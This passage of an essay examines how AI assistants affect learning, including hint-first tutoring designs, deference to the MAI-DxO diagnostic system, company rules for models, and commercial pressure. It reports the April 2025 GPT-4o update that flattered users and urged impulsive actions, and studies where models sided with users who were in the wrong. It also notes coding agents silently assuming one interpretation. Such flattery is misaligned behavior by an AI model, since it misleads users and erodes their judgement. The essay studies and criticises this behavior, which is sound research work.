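Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, applied similar ideas to people who design charts. They first compared 12 conversations with human experts and 12 with ChatGPT about the same charts. ChatGPT offered ready-made solutions 73 times and never gave hints or other partial support. The experts offered them 23 times and gave partial support 32 times. The researchers then wrote instructions that made ChatGPT behave more like the experts and called the result DesignMentor.

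In their main example, an analyst asks whether the colors in a chart of the world's power plants make sense. DesignMentor first asks about her goal and her audience. It then points out that fifteen colors are hard to tell apart and suggests using color to group related fuels. When she worries that broad groups would hide important fuels, it explains how to keep those fuels distinct. It waits until she asks about specific colors before proposing greens and blues for renewables, purple for nuclear, and browns and grays for fossil fuels.

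In the test, 24 people who make charts brought their own charts and tried both DesignMentor and an ordinary chatbot. They found that DesignMentor made them think more about their design but took more effort. People who were still exploring ideas or developing a chart strongly preferred it, while some who were evaluating a chart preferred direct answers. Ahn and colleagues didn't test anyone's later work without help, so we don't know from this study whether people became better designers. The results suggest that someone may want a mentor at the start of a project and a quick answer at the end, which is a reason to let people change the kind of help they get as they work.

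### A sequence for a programmer

Suppose a programmer who is learning Python wants to delete the negative numbers from a list of readings. She writes:

```
for r in readings:
    if r < 0:
        readings.remove(r)
```

A student tries her code on the list 4, −1, −2, 5 and gets 4, −2, 5. She pastes the code into an assistant and clicks "Check my attempt", a button that Maier and colleagues suggest placing next to exercises.

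The assistant first comments on the faulty line. It says that her test for negative numbers is right, but the loop skips −2 because the last line changes the list while the loop is still going through it. This shows her where the problem is and lets her fix it herself. A vaguer question, such as whether her loop covers every case, would be easier to ignore.

If she is still stuck, she can ask for a hint. The assistant explains that deleting −1 moves −2 into its position just as the loop moves on to the next one, and asks how she could keep the numbers she wants without changing the original list while looping over it.

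A "Show the solution" button stays on the screen throughout. If she clicks it, even before trying anything, she gets the answer at once:

```
readings = [r for r in readings if r >= 0]
```

The assistant explains in one sentence that this line builds a new list from the readings she wants to keep. It doesn't ask whether she is sure. It can add that it chose the method this time, so she has practised reading a solution but not finding one.

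The last step is an optional one-minute check. A similar loop is meant to delete the even numbers from the list 2, 4, 6, 7, and she predicts what it will actually leave. The answer is 4 and 7, because the loop skips the 4. If she predicts only 7, she hasn't yet understood the fault. She can run the code to check her answer, so she doesn't need the assistant to mark it.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The check could help researchers do so because, unlike ordinary chat logs, it records what she can do without help. Fan proposes that researchers link people's chat records, with their consent, to tests of this kind. If the check is optional, the data would be incomplete, since the people who skip it may be the ones who copied the solution.

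## When to teach and when to just answer

The programmer in that sequence was learning Python. A colleague who only needs to remove the negative readings before a meeting would want the one-line solution and could reasonably be annoyed by a comment on the loop.

Many people who use an assistant want a letter translated or a spreadsheet fixed, and have no plans to become translators or spreadsheet experts. Designers who withhold the result to build these users' skills are being paternalistic, because they override the users' choice for the users' own good.

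This objection also limits what we can conclude from the skill-loss trials. In those trials, a lower score without the assistant counts as a loss, which it is for a student with an exam coming up. But it may not harm someone who never wanted the skill and will nearly always have the assistant. Learning also takes time, and a person who studied everything she asked about would have less time for the subjects she cares about.

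In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) make an ambitious argument for protecting the user's part of the work. They hold that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or essay is only a trace of that process. But they worry about people who are still learning, and consider it unclear whether using AI also harms skills people already have. Their argument gives no reason to make an adult learn a skill she doesn't want.

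A "Show the solution" button removes most of the paternalism, since everyone can get the answer. Some remains because designers still decide what users see first, and each extra question takes time from people who didn't want a lesson.

### When the AI is more accurate

The objection is stronger when the AI is better at the task than the person. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of medical experts. The panel first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam, then orders tests, considers the results and revises its working diagnosis.

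Earlier medical AI typically received all the symptoms and test results at once, and researchers usually compared it with doctors on multiple-choice questions. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Lapid reports that the system's investigations cost less than the doctors' did, so its lead did not come from ordering every possible test.

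These figures show roughly what a physician should do when she and the system disagree. Suppose she is right on 36% of the hard cases. The system is wrong on 17%, so she can be the only one who is right on at most 17%. In that best case for her, both are right on 19% and only the system is right on 64%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the system 79% of the time (64 ÷ (64 + 17)). The same calculation gives 73% for the emergency cases. Unless she has some way to tell which of the system's diagnoses are wrong, she should generally adopt them, even though this is deference in the full sense.

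The test used simulated cases, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better. EconoTimes also points out that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, who would often handle cases this hard. The emergency cases are therefore a better guide to ordinary practice. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will use the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

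### Easy questions that models get wrong

An AI that does well on hard problems can still fail on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, made up of four versions each of 136 problems. One problem was to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development.

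The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%.

The stricter measure matters most to people who need many answers to all be right. If an assistant has a 97% chance of reading each of 16 receipts correctly and its errors are independent, it gets them all right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). For someone who asks one question, the single-try figure is more relevant, and it is higher than the 90.8% that individual people scored on the original version of each question. That comparison is rough, because the researchers had dropped questions that people found hard and picked ones that models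 found hard.

People and models also struggled with different kinds of questions. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) and best on questions about images (84%). On the final set, models did best on mathematics and procedures (98%) and worst on images (83%). Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Looking at the picture oneself is therefore most useful on image questions, where models are weakest, and it often takes only a moment.

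A quick look at an assistant's answer won't catch every error. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Testing the assistant on a similar question first doesn't help much either, because when one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four versions of a question, it usually had trouble with only one of them.

This doesn't refute the case for following MAI-DxO, which is a different system doing a different job, and how well a system counts mugs is weak evidence of how well it reads X-rays. But a good record on diagnosis is a reason to defer only on diagnosis, and users still have to check how the assistant performs on other kinds of task.

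### What users still need to know

Before choosing the dose of many drugs, doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. A standard estimate, the Cockcroft–Gault formula, uses the patient's age, weight and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. For a 76-year-old woman who weighs 54 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, it gives

(140 − 76) × 54 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.2) = 34 mL/min.

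An assistant that left out the 0.85 would answer 40, which looks just as plausible. A pharmacist who knows the formula could spot the omission if the assistant showed its working. Someone who had never learned it would have nothing to compare the answer with. This is a good reason to know something about the task, but checking an answer doesn't require the whole skill. Recognizing a formula is easier than recalling it, and much easier than knowing where it came from.

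People also need to work without the assistant in exams, during outages and in conversations where nobody can stop to type. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, and a tourist who wants a menu translated may almost never be in that position.

Someone also has to decide what to ask for. Richardson and colleagues argue that current AI systems work within objectives that people give them. When a request leaves the problem open, coding agents mostly assume one interpretation without saying so. AI can do some of this work, as MAI-DxO does when it chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. It is much less clear that AI should decide whether a frail patient would want another unpleasant test, because that depends on what she values.

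Finally, some people would want to learn if they thought about it. A student who asks for a solution may wish during the exam that she had worked it out herself. She may also misjudge how much less she learns by skipping the work. The Turkish students who used GPT Base learned less without noticing, so their preference for full answers was partly based on a mistake. Telling people they may learn less respects their choice more than withholding the answer does, which is an argument for metacognitive feedback.

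### A break-even example

The following figures are invented, to illustrate when a lesson is worth the time. Suppose it takes t extra minutes now, and has a probability q of sticking. If it sticks, it saves b minutes each time the person later does the task without the assistant. Over n such occasions, the lesson pays if

qnb > t, or n > t/(qb).

If a lesson takes 20 minutes, has a 50% chance of sticking, and would save 10 minutes each time the person does the task without help, they can expect to break even after four tasks. That number changes a lot when any one of these assumptions changes.

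| Change to the example | Unaided uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The lesson has only a 20% chance of sticking | 10 |
| A deadline makes each minute now worth three later ones | 12 |
| The skill saves only 2 minutes each time | 20 |

Occasions when the assistant is available don't count towards n, because the person could ask again. But knowing the subject may still help her catch the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, each error she misses wastes an hour, and learning the subject lets her catch half the errors. The knowledge then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes per use, or 0.75 minutes after allowing for the chance that the lesson doesn't stick. She recovers the time she spent learning after 27 uses, or about six months of weekly use, even if she never has to work without the assistant.

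If the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, she needs 134 uses, which would take more than two and a half years. As assistants become more accurate, catching errors becomes a weaker reason to learn, except where a single error can do serious harm.

The user usually knows her deadline and how often the task will come up far better than the assistant does, which favors letting her choose. She may know less about q and b, since people judge poorly how much they learn, and an assistant could help by telling her what other learners gained.

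### What the companies' rules ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. They also want Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which they distinguish from just following instructions or pleasing the user. These two aims can conflict, for instance when a student asks for a finished essay.

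The test for Claude is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse her reliance on it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should just provide it. The situation changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

This works well for the programmer and her colleague. It is harder to apply to a student who hasn't mentioned her aims, because her answer could depend on when she reflects. She might endorse copying the night before the deadline and regret it after the exam. Claude would have to guess her considered view from a few lines of text, and if it guessed wrong, it would be paternalistic again.

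Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, because rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a rule that every answer must start with a hint would fail a colleague who needs the answer before a meeting. They accept that judgement is less predictable. This is a drawback in education, because a teacher planning a lesson needs to know whether the software will give hints first.

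OpenAI gives the model less to decide. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. Models should follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's set of rules, and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says this is because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Under this approach, a school could build a tutor that withholds solutions, while someone using an ordinary assistant could ask for a lesson or a result and expect to get it.

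The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions when appropriate, avoiding sycophancy and avoiding "overstepping". A lesson the user didn't ask for could well count as overstepping. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people. It tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which are different problems from losing a skill such as adding fractions.

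The two approaches differ most when a student asks only for an answer. Anthropic's test requires Claude to consider whether she would endorse relying on it, while OpenAI's approach gives her request more weight unless a developer has said otherwise. Both documents describe intended behavior, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude might not always behave as theirs describes.

### Fitting the help to the person

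Richardson and colleagues suggest deciding which parts of the work to leave with the person, instead of treating help as a single scale from hints to full solutions, as designers often do. They list seven parts, and this table shows four of them.

| Part of the work | The assistant leaves it to the user | The assistant takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Making attempts | Offers the next question or a counterexample | Supplies the answer |
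| Dealing with uncertainty | Points out an ambiguity and leaves it open | Settles it confidently |
| Framing the problem | Lets the user decide what the problem is | Decides this in advance |
| Reasoning with others | Holds a well-founded view when challenged | Gives in and flatters |

A person can hand over one part of a task and keep another, which helps to answer the paternalism objection. An architect might want the assistant to do all the calculations for a staircase while she decides what the staircase is for. But the table has to be paired with an account of the user's goal, because leaving an ambiguity open may be good for a philosophy student and bad for a nurse who has to act within a minute.

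There is little direct evidence for such designs. Richardson and colleagues describe a small study in which people using a chatbot that answered every question did better on an immediate test than people using a Socratic one, which teaches by asking questions. Most people with the Socratic chatbot had stopped engaging with it. Apart from the Turkish trial, Richardson and colleagues found no adequately large randomized trial that compared how well users of the two kinds of assistant later performed without help. They also found none that measured abilities such as noticing that a question has no single answer.

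Software can also learn which kind of help to give. In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues used records of earlier decisions to train programs that chose what help each person saw and when. They trained some programs to make people's decisions more accurate and others to help people learn. In two experiments, people made more accurate decisions with the programs trained for accuracy than with any other support. The programs trained for learning improved learning only some of the time. An assistant that adapts well to the current task may therefore teach people very little.

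Researchers set the goal for those programs. A general assistant has to find out the user's goal, which the wording of a request often doesn't reveal. A photo of a worksheet could come from a child, a parent checking the child's homework or the teacher who wrote it. The assistant can use what the person has already said or where the software is running, such as a course website. It can also ask, "Are you practising this, or do you just need the result?" The question takes a few seconds to answer, and the assistant could remember the reply for the rest of the project.

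### One request from three people

Suppose that three people type the same request for the kidney estimate of the 76-year-old woman. The first is a pharmacy student preparing for an exam, in which she will have to do such calculations alone. She should get a hint, with a button for the full solution:

> You can use the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which starts with 140 minus her age. What do you multiply that by, and what do you divide it by?

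The second is an experienced hospital pharmacist with six prescriptions waiting. He has done the calculation hundreds of times, and needs a result that he can check at a glance:

> Her estimated creatinine clearance is 34 mL/min by Cockcroft–Gault: (140 − 76) × 54 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.2). The formula assumes her creatinine level is stable.

The third is a trainee doctor who is about to prescribe for this patient. Withholding the number would be wrong, because a delay or an arithmetic error could harm a patient who never agreed to be part of a lesson. But a trainee who always relies on AI may never develop the skill. Richardson and colleagues report that medical education researchers call this risk "never-skilling".

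The skill at risk here is mostly judgement, since hospital software can do the arithmetic. The trainee has to learn when the estimate doesn't fit the patient, for instance because her kidneys are failing quickly and her creatinine level hasn't caught up. The assistant should therefore give her the pharmacist's answer and leave that decision with her:

> Do her last few creatinine results look stable? If they don't, would you still use this number to choose the dose?

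If the patient can't wait, the question can come after the prescription, but the warning about stable creatinine should stay in the first reply. Later, away from the ward, the trainee could practise on invented patients without the assistant. One case could leave out the earlier creatinine results and still ask for a single dose. Richardson and colleagues propose tests like this, which score whether a person notices when there isn't enough information and holds back from a confident answer.

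An assistant that can't tell which of the three is asking should give the pharmacist's reply and offer a practice question. A student who wanted a hint loses one attempt but can try again with new numbers, while giving a hint to someone on the ward could delay a patient's treatment. On a pharmacy course's own website, where nearly everyone is a student and no patient is waiting, a hint is the better default.

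## Commercial pressure to please and to answer at once

A pharmacy student who asks an AI assistant to estimate a patient's kidney function and gets a hint instead may click thumbs-down in annoyance. The company that runs the assistant can record that click at once, but it will probably never find out if the hint later helps her pass an exam.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how clicks like hers can change an assistant. In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. Before launching a new version, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they use it.

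Users' immediate reactions can therefore shape an assistant both in training and in the decision to launch it. The table shows how this might happen with an invented student practising fractions.

| | If she gets full solutions | If she gets hints | Can the company see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That evening | She clicks thumbs-up | She clicks thumbs-down | Yes |
| The next day | She comes back with more exercises | She tries another assistant | Yes |
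| In an exam three weeks later | She can't add 3/4 and 1/6 | She can | No |

With many students like her, training would favor full solutions, even if nobody at the company wanted students to learn less. Hired raters who mark down hedged answers can similarly lead the assistant to hedge less.

Real students don't always dislike hints. In the Turkish trial, students who used GPT Tutor overestimated how much it had helped them, while those who used GPT Base didn't notice that it had harmed their learning. The main problem is that ratings are a poor measure of learning, whichever kind of help people prefer.

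### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

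The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user shows the assistant a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest reply 7 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 5 and 8. If the clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

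honest: 7(1 − w) + 5w = 7 − 2w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 8w = 6 + 2w.

Training favors the flattering reply once w is above 0.25. Suppose w starts at 0.20 and two separate changes to the training each raise it by 0.04. Either change alone brings w to only 0.24, so training still favors the honest reply. Together they bring w to 0.28, and training favors the flattering reply, even though each signal's scores for the two replies are unchanged.

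OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or describe how the model behaved with each change alone, so they can't show how much the clicks contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the company had never added a reward of this kind before and that using thumbs-up data at all was "risky". But OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. The difference may have been that the ratings entered the reward more directly this time.

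OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

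Afterward, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes are sensible. OpenAI's account is also believable, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own mistake. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the episode shows that a written rule isn't enough if training rewards the behavior it discourages.

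In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery, which people may tire of. It would help less with learning, because a student who copies her homework for a year may be satisfied all year. OpenAI caught the flattery within days partly because anyone could see it in a single reply, but a student's loss of practice can't be seen that way.

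### People prefer advice that flatters them

The GPT-4o episode is one case at one company. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026; preprint 2025) tests how common such flattery is and how people respond to it.

The researchers first gave 11 models questions about personal matters, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Individual people would surely have sided with some of these writers too, so comparing the models with the forum's verdict exaggerates how much they differ from any one human adviser.

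They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on ratings from 1 to 7.

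| | Imagined conflict, varying the AI's style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the supposed adviser (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

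So people preferred the advice that made them less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warm, human style nor telling people that the advice came from a person made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair things. Making the same flattery sound more neutral or labeling it as AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

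This is strong evidence that people rate approval above criticism. It doesn't show how they would rate something in between, such as a tactful reply that asks how the other person saw the argument. Many good hints are also in between, since they neither praise the student nor tell her she is wrong. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. Some participants in the live chats may also have been in the right.

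### How users rated real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. In their framework, an assistant disempowers someone when it makes her beliefs less accurate, or leads her to make value judgements that aren't really hers or to act against her own values. In one pattern they found, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent its text word for word, and came back for the next message.

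A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for these harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations where the harms were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

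Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs in the transcript that the harm had actually happened, ratings were below average for value judgements and actions, but above average when users had come to believe something false.

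The method partly explains the fall in ratings, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of harm, and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Someone who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to complain, and asking her again a month later may not help. The Turkish students who used GPT Base were in a similar position.

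These ratings can't show that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation, because each rating covers the whole exchange and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, though the pattern was similar across topics. The study offers even less evidence about skills. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Their results support the view that users can approve of harmful conversations, but the study didn't measure how people rate an assistant that stops them learning.

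Raw clicks usually affect a model indirectly, through a reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would pass on the preference they had seen. They wrote 360 prompts likely to bring out disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. They then chose the reply the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. If the reward model tended to score disempowering replies higher, these should have become more common among the chosen replies as the sets grew.

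Their share barely changed. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither amplified nor corrected users' apparent preference. So a company can keep raw approval from dominating its training and still have nothing in the reward that protects users' own judgement.

### What each way of paying rewards

Ratings matter to a company because it needs users, and it can earn money from users in several ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists subscriptions, services for businesses, usage-based fees and advertising. The last column of this table is an inference from how the payments work.

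| Source of income | What brings in more money | Likely effect on teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | People who keep renewing | Good lessons can win subscribers, but someone who has learned the subject may cancel |
| Usage fees | More requests and longer replies | A long lesson earns more than a quick answer, but customers want small bills |
| Advertising | More replies that can carry ads, and more clicks | Return visits pay whether or not anyone learns |
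| Sales to schools | Contracts that staff renew | Learning pays if the school measures it |
| Sales to employers | Contracts that managers renew | Finished work pays now, while skills pay only if staff stay |

Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising don't always reward a quick answer. A student who works through six hints uses more computing than one who copies a single solution. With a flat subscription, the company pays for the extra computing, but with usage fees it can charge for it. With advertising, six replies offer more places for an ad than one. Companies feel pressure to give full solutions mostly because they fear that an impatient student will leave.

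Schools and employers differ from the other customers because the person who pays is often not the person who uses the assistant. A school can choose a tutor that its students find annoying, and some can require ChatGPT's study mode on accounts they manage. But students may not use what their school buys, as the small number of messages to Khanmigo showed. Employers have mixed incentives to pay for teaching. A firm that gives its trainees full solutions gets finished work now, and if they leave after two years, their next employer bears much of the cost of their missing skills.

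#### Advertising in chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads with adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans would have no ads. Labeled ads relevant to the conversation could appear below answers, such as an ad for hot sauce below recipes for a Mexican dinner. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

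Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from an assistant's answers give a company a reason to maximize how long people use the assistant and how often they return. It also notes that the most useful exchange may be a short one. The argument describes the incentive correctly, but subscriptions also reward a company for making people return. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make this argument. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company paired its pledge to keep Claude ad-free with a Super Bowl commercial aimed at rivals that were adding ads.

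The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises a more direct worry. If a company trained a model to bring in advertising revenue, users could no longer be sure that accuracy came before profit. OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence answers, which rules out such training if the company keeps its promise. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Those measures are a weak test of whether answers have changed, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic AI more.

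By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, and its ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is at most about $1 per user per year, though the amount varied widely because many users saw no ads. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, roughly as much as the ads shown to a hundred average users brought in. At that point, OpenAI had more to gain from turning free users into subscribers than from showing each of them a few more ads.

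That balance may change. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before the announcement, advertising agencies had complained that they were not seeing results. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a more visual ad format and better tools for measuring whether ads work. The company has a much stronger commercial reason to find out whether a conversation leads to a sale than whether it leads to learning.

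Ads probably have little direct effect on schoolchildren. In its first ad tests, OpenAI didn't show ads to anyone who said they were under 18 or whom its software judged to be. But a company can still benefit if a teenager gets used to its assistant and keeps using it as an adult.

### The case for answering at once

Much of what looks like commercial pressure is people wanting something useful. A pharmacist with six prescriptions waiting benefits from a fast answer, and so does his next patient. If he rates that answer highly, the company learns something true about his needs. Ratings also help companies find ordinary faults. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful signal because it usually means something went wrong.

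A company that makes all its users think before they see an answer may also lose the ones it hoped to teach. Many people dislike this and can easily switch to another assistant. If every company started with hints, none would lose customers by doing so, but each could then win customers from the others by dropping the hints. A company acting alone can more easily offer an optional study mode, which doesn't drive away impatient users. This is probably one reason study modes are easy to switch off.

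Advertising also has benefits for learners. OpenAI argues that it helps pay for free access, and a student who can't afford a subscription may learn more with a good free assistant than with none. Users of the free version can also opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. That limit might help a student who relies on the assistant for every exercise, though OpenAI doesn't offer it for that purpose.

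Companies can make money from reliability too. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although the users who tested it had liked it. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next. These cases suggest that companies don't always give users whatever earns the most thumbs-up clicks, and they count against Cheng and colleagues' view that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

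Competition probably does more to reduce wrong answers than to prevent users from losing practice. A programmer whose code fails notices the same day and may switch to a more accurate assistant. A student who would have learned more without the assistant can't see what she missed, so she has no reason to switch.

### Putting learning into the numbers

A company could measure unaided performance directly. It could randomly give some volunteers hints first and others full solutions, then invite everyone to a short test without help a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, such a trial needs about

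n = 16/d²

people in each group. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in total. If only 2% of those invited took the test, the company would have to invite 160,000 people. That is about one in 7,500 of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2026.

A large company could therefore find enough people, but getting a fair sample is harder. The 2% who take a test may be unusually keen, and hints may drive away students who would have done badly, which would make the hints look better than they are. Paying people to take the test would help with both problems. The company would also have to act on the result. It could let a clear fall in unaided performance block a launch, as OpenAI decided to do for problems with behavior.

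Outsiders would need some access to check such results, because a company could choose a test that suits its product. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of how people use Claude. This lets researchers ask questions that Anthropic might not. But they would still have to link usage records to tests of unaided performance, as Fan proposes.

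#### Ratings that come later

Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on longer-term outcomes rather than immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users from time to time. For example, an assistant could ask a student after her exam, when she knows which questions she couldn't answer, whether the help she got in the past month had prepared her.

Later ratings should work best for things people come to regret, such as a message to a former partner that didn't sound like them. They work less well for losses nobody notices, and they are harder to use in training. A student may have had 40 conversations before the exam, and one rating can't show which of them helped. If she failed because she was ill, the rating would penalize all 40. A company would need ratings from many students to separate the effect of the help from everything else that happened that month.

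A company would learn more from ratings and test results together than from either alone. If students who got full solutions are happier but score lower, the company at least knows how much less they learn from the answers they prefer.

#### Buyers who ask for evidence

Schools are in the best position to reward learning because they already test students without help. A school district could randomly assign students to an AI tutor or to whatever they use now, test them some weeks after practice, and make the tutor's contract depend on the results. It should avoid paying by minutes of use or exercises completed, since both can rise without students learning more.

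Such trials are expensive. The gain in Tennessee was about 0.06 standard deviations a year, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 4,400 students per group by the formula above. Assigning whole grades rather than individual students usually requires more students, although adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce the number. Few districts could do this alone, but several could share one trial and publish the result. An employer could run a simpler version by occasionally giving its trainees a task without the assistant, which would show whether they were learning to do the work themselves.

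#### Rules

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Their measure, the share of replies that endorse what the user did, would suit such tests because anyone can apply it to a new model in the same way. Auditors could test teaching similarly by sending an assistant messages from invented students who say they are practising, and counting how often it gives the full solution unasked. This would measure what help the assistant offers but not whether anyone learns from it, so it would work best alongside trials.

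Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

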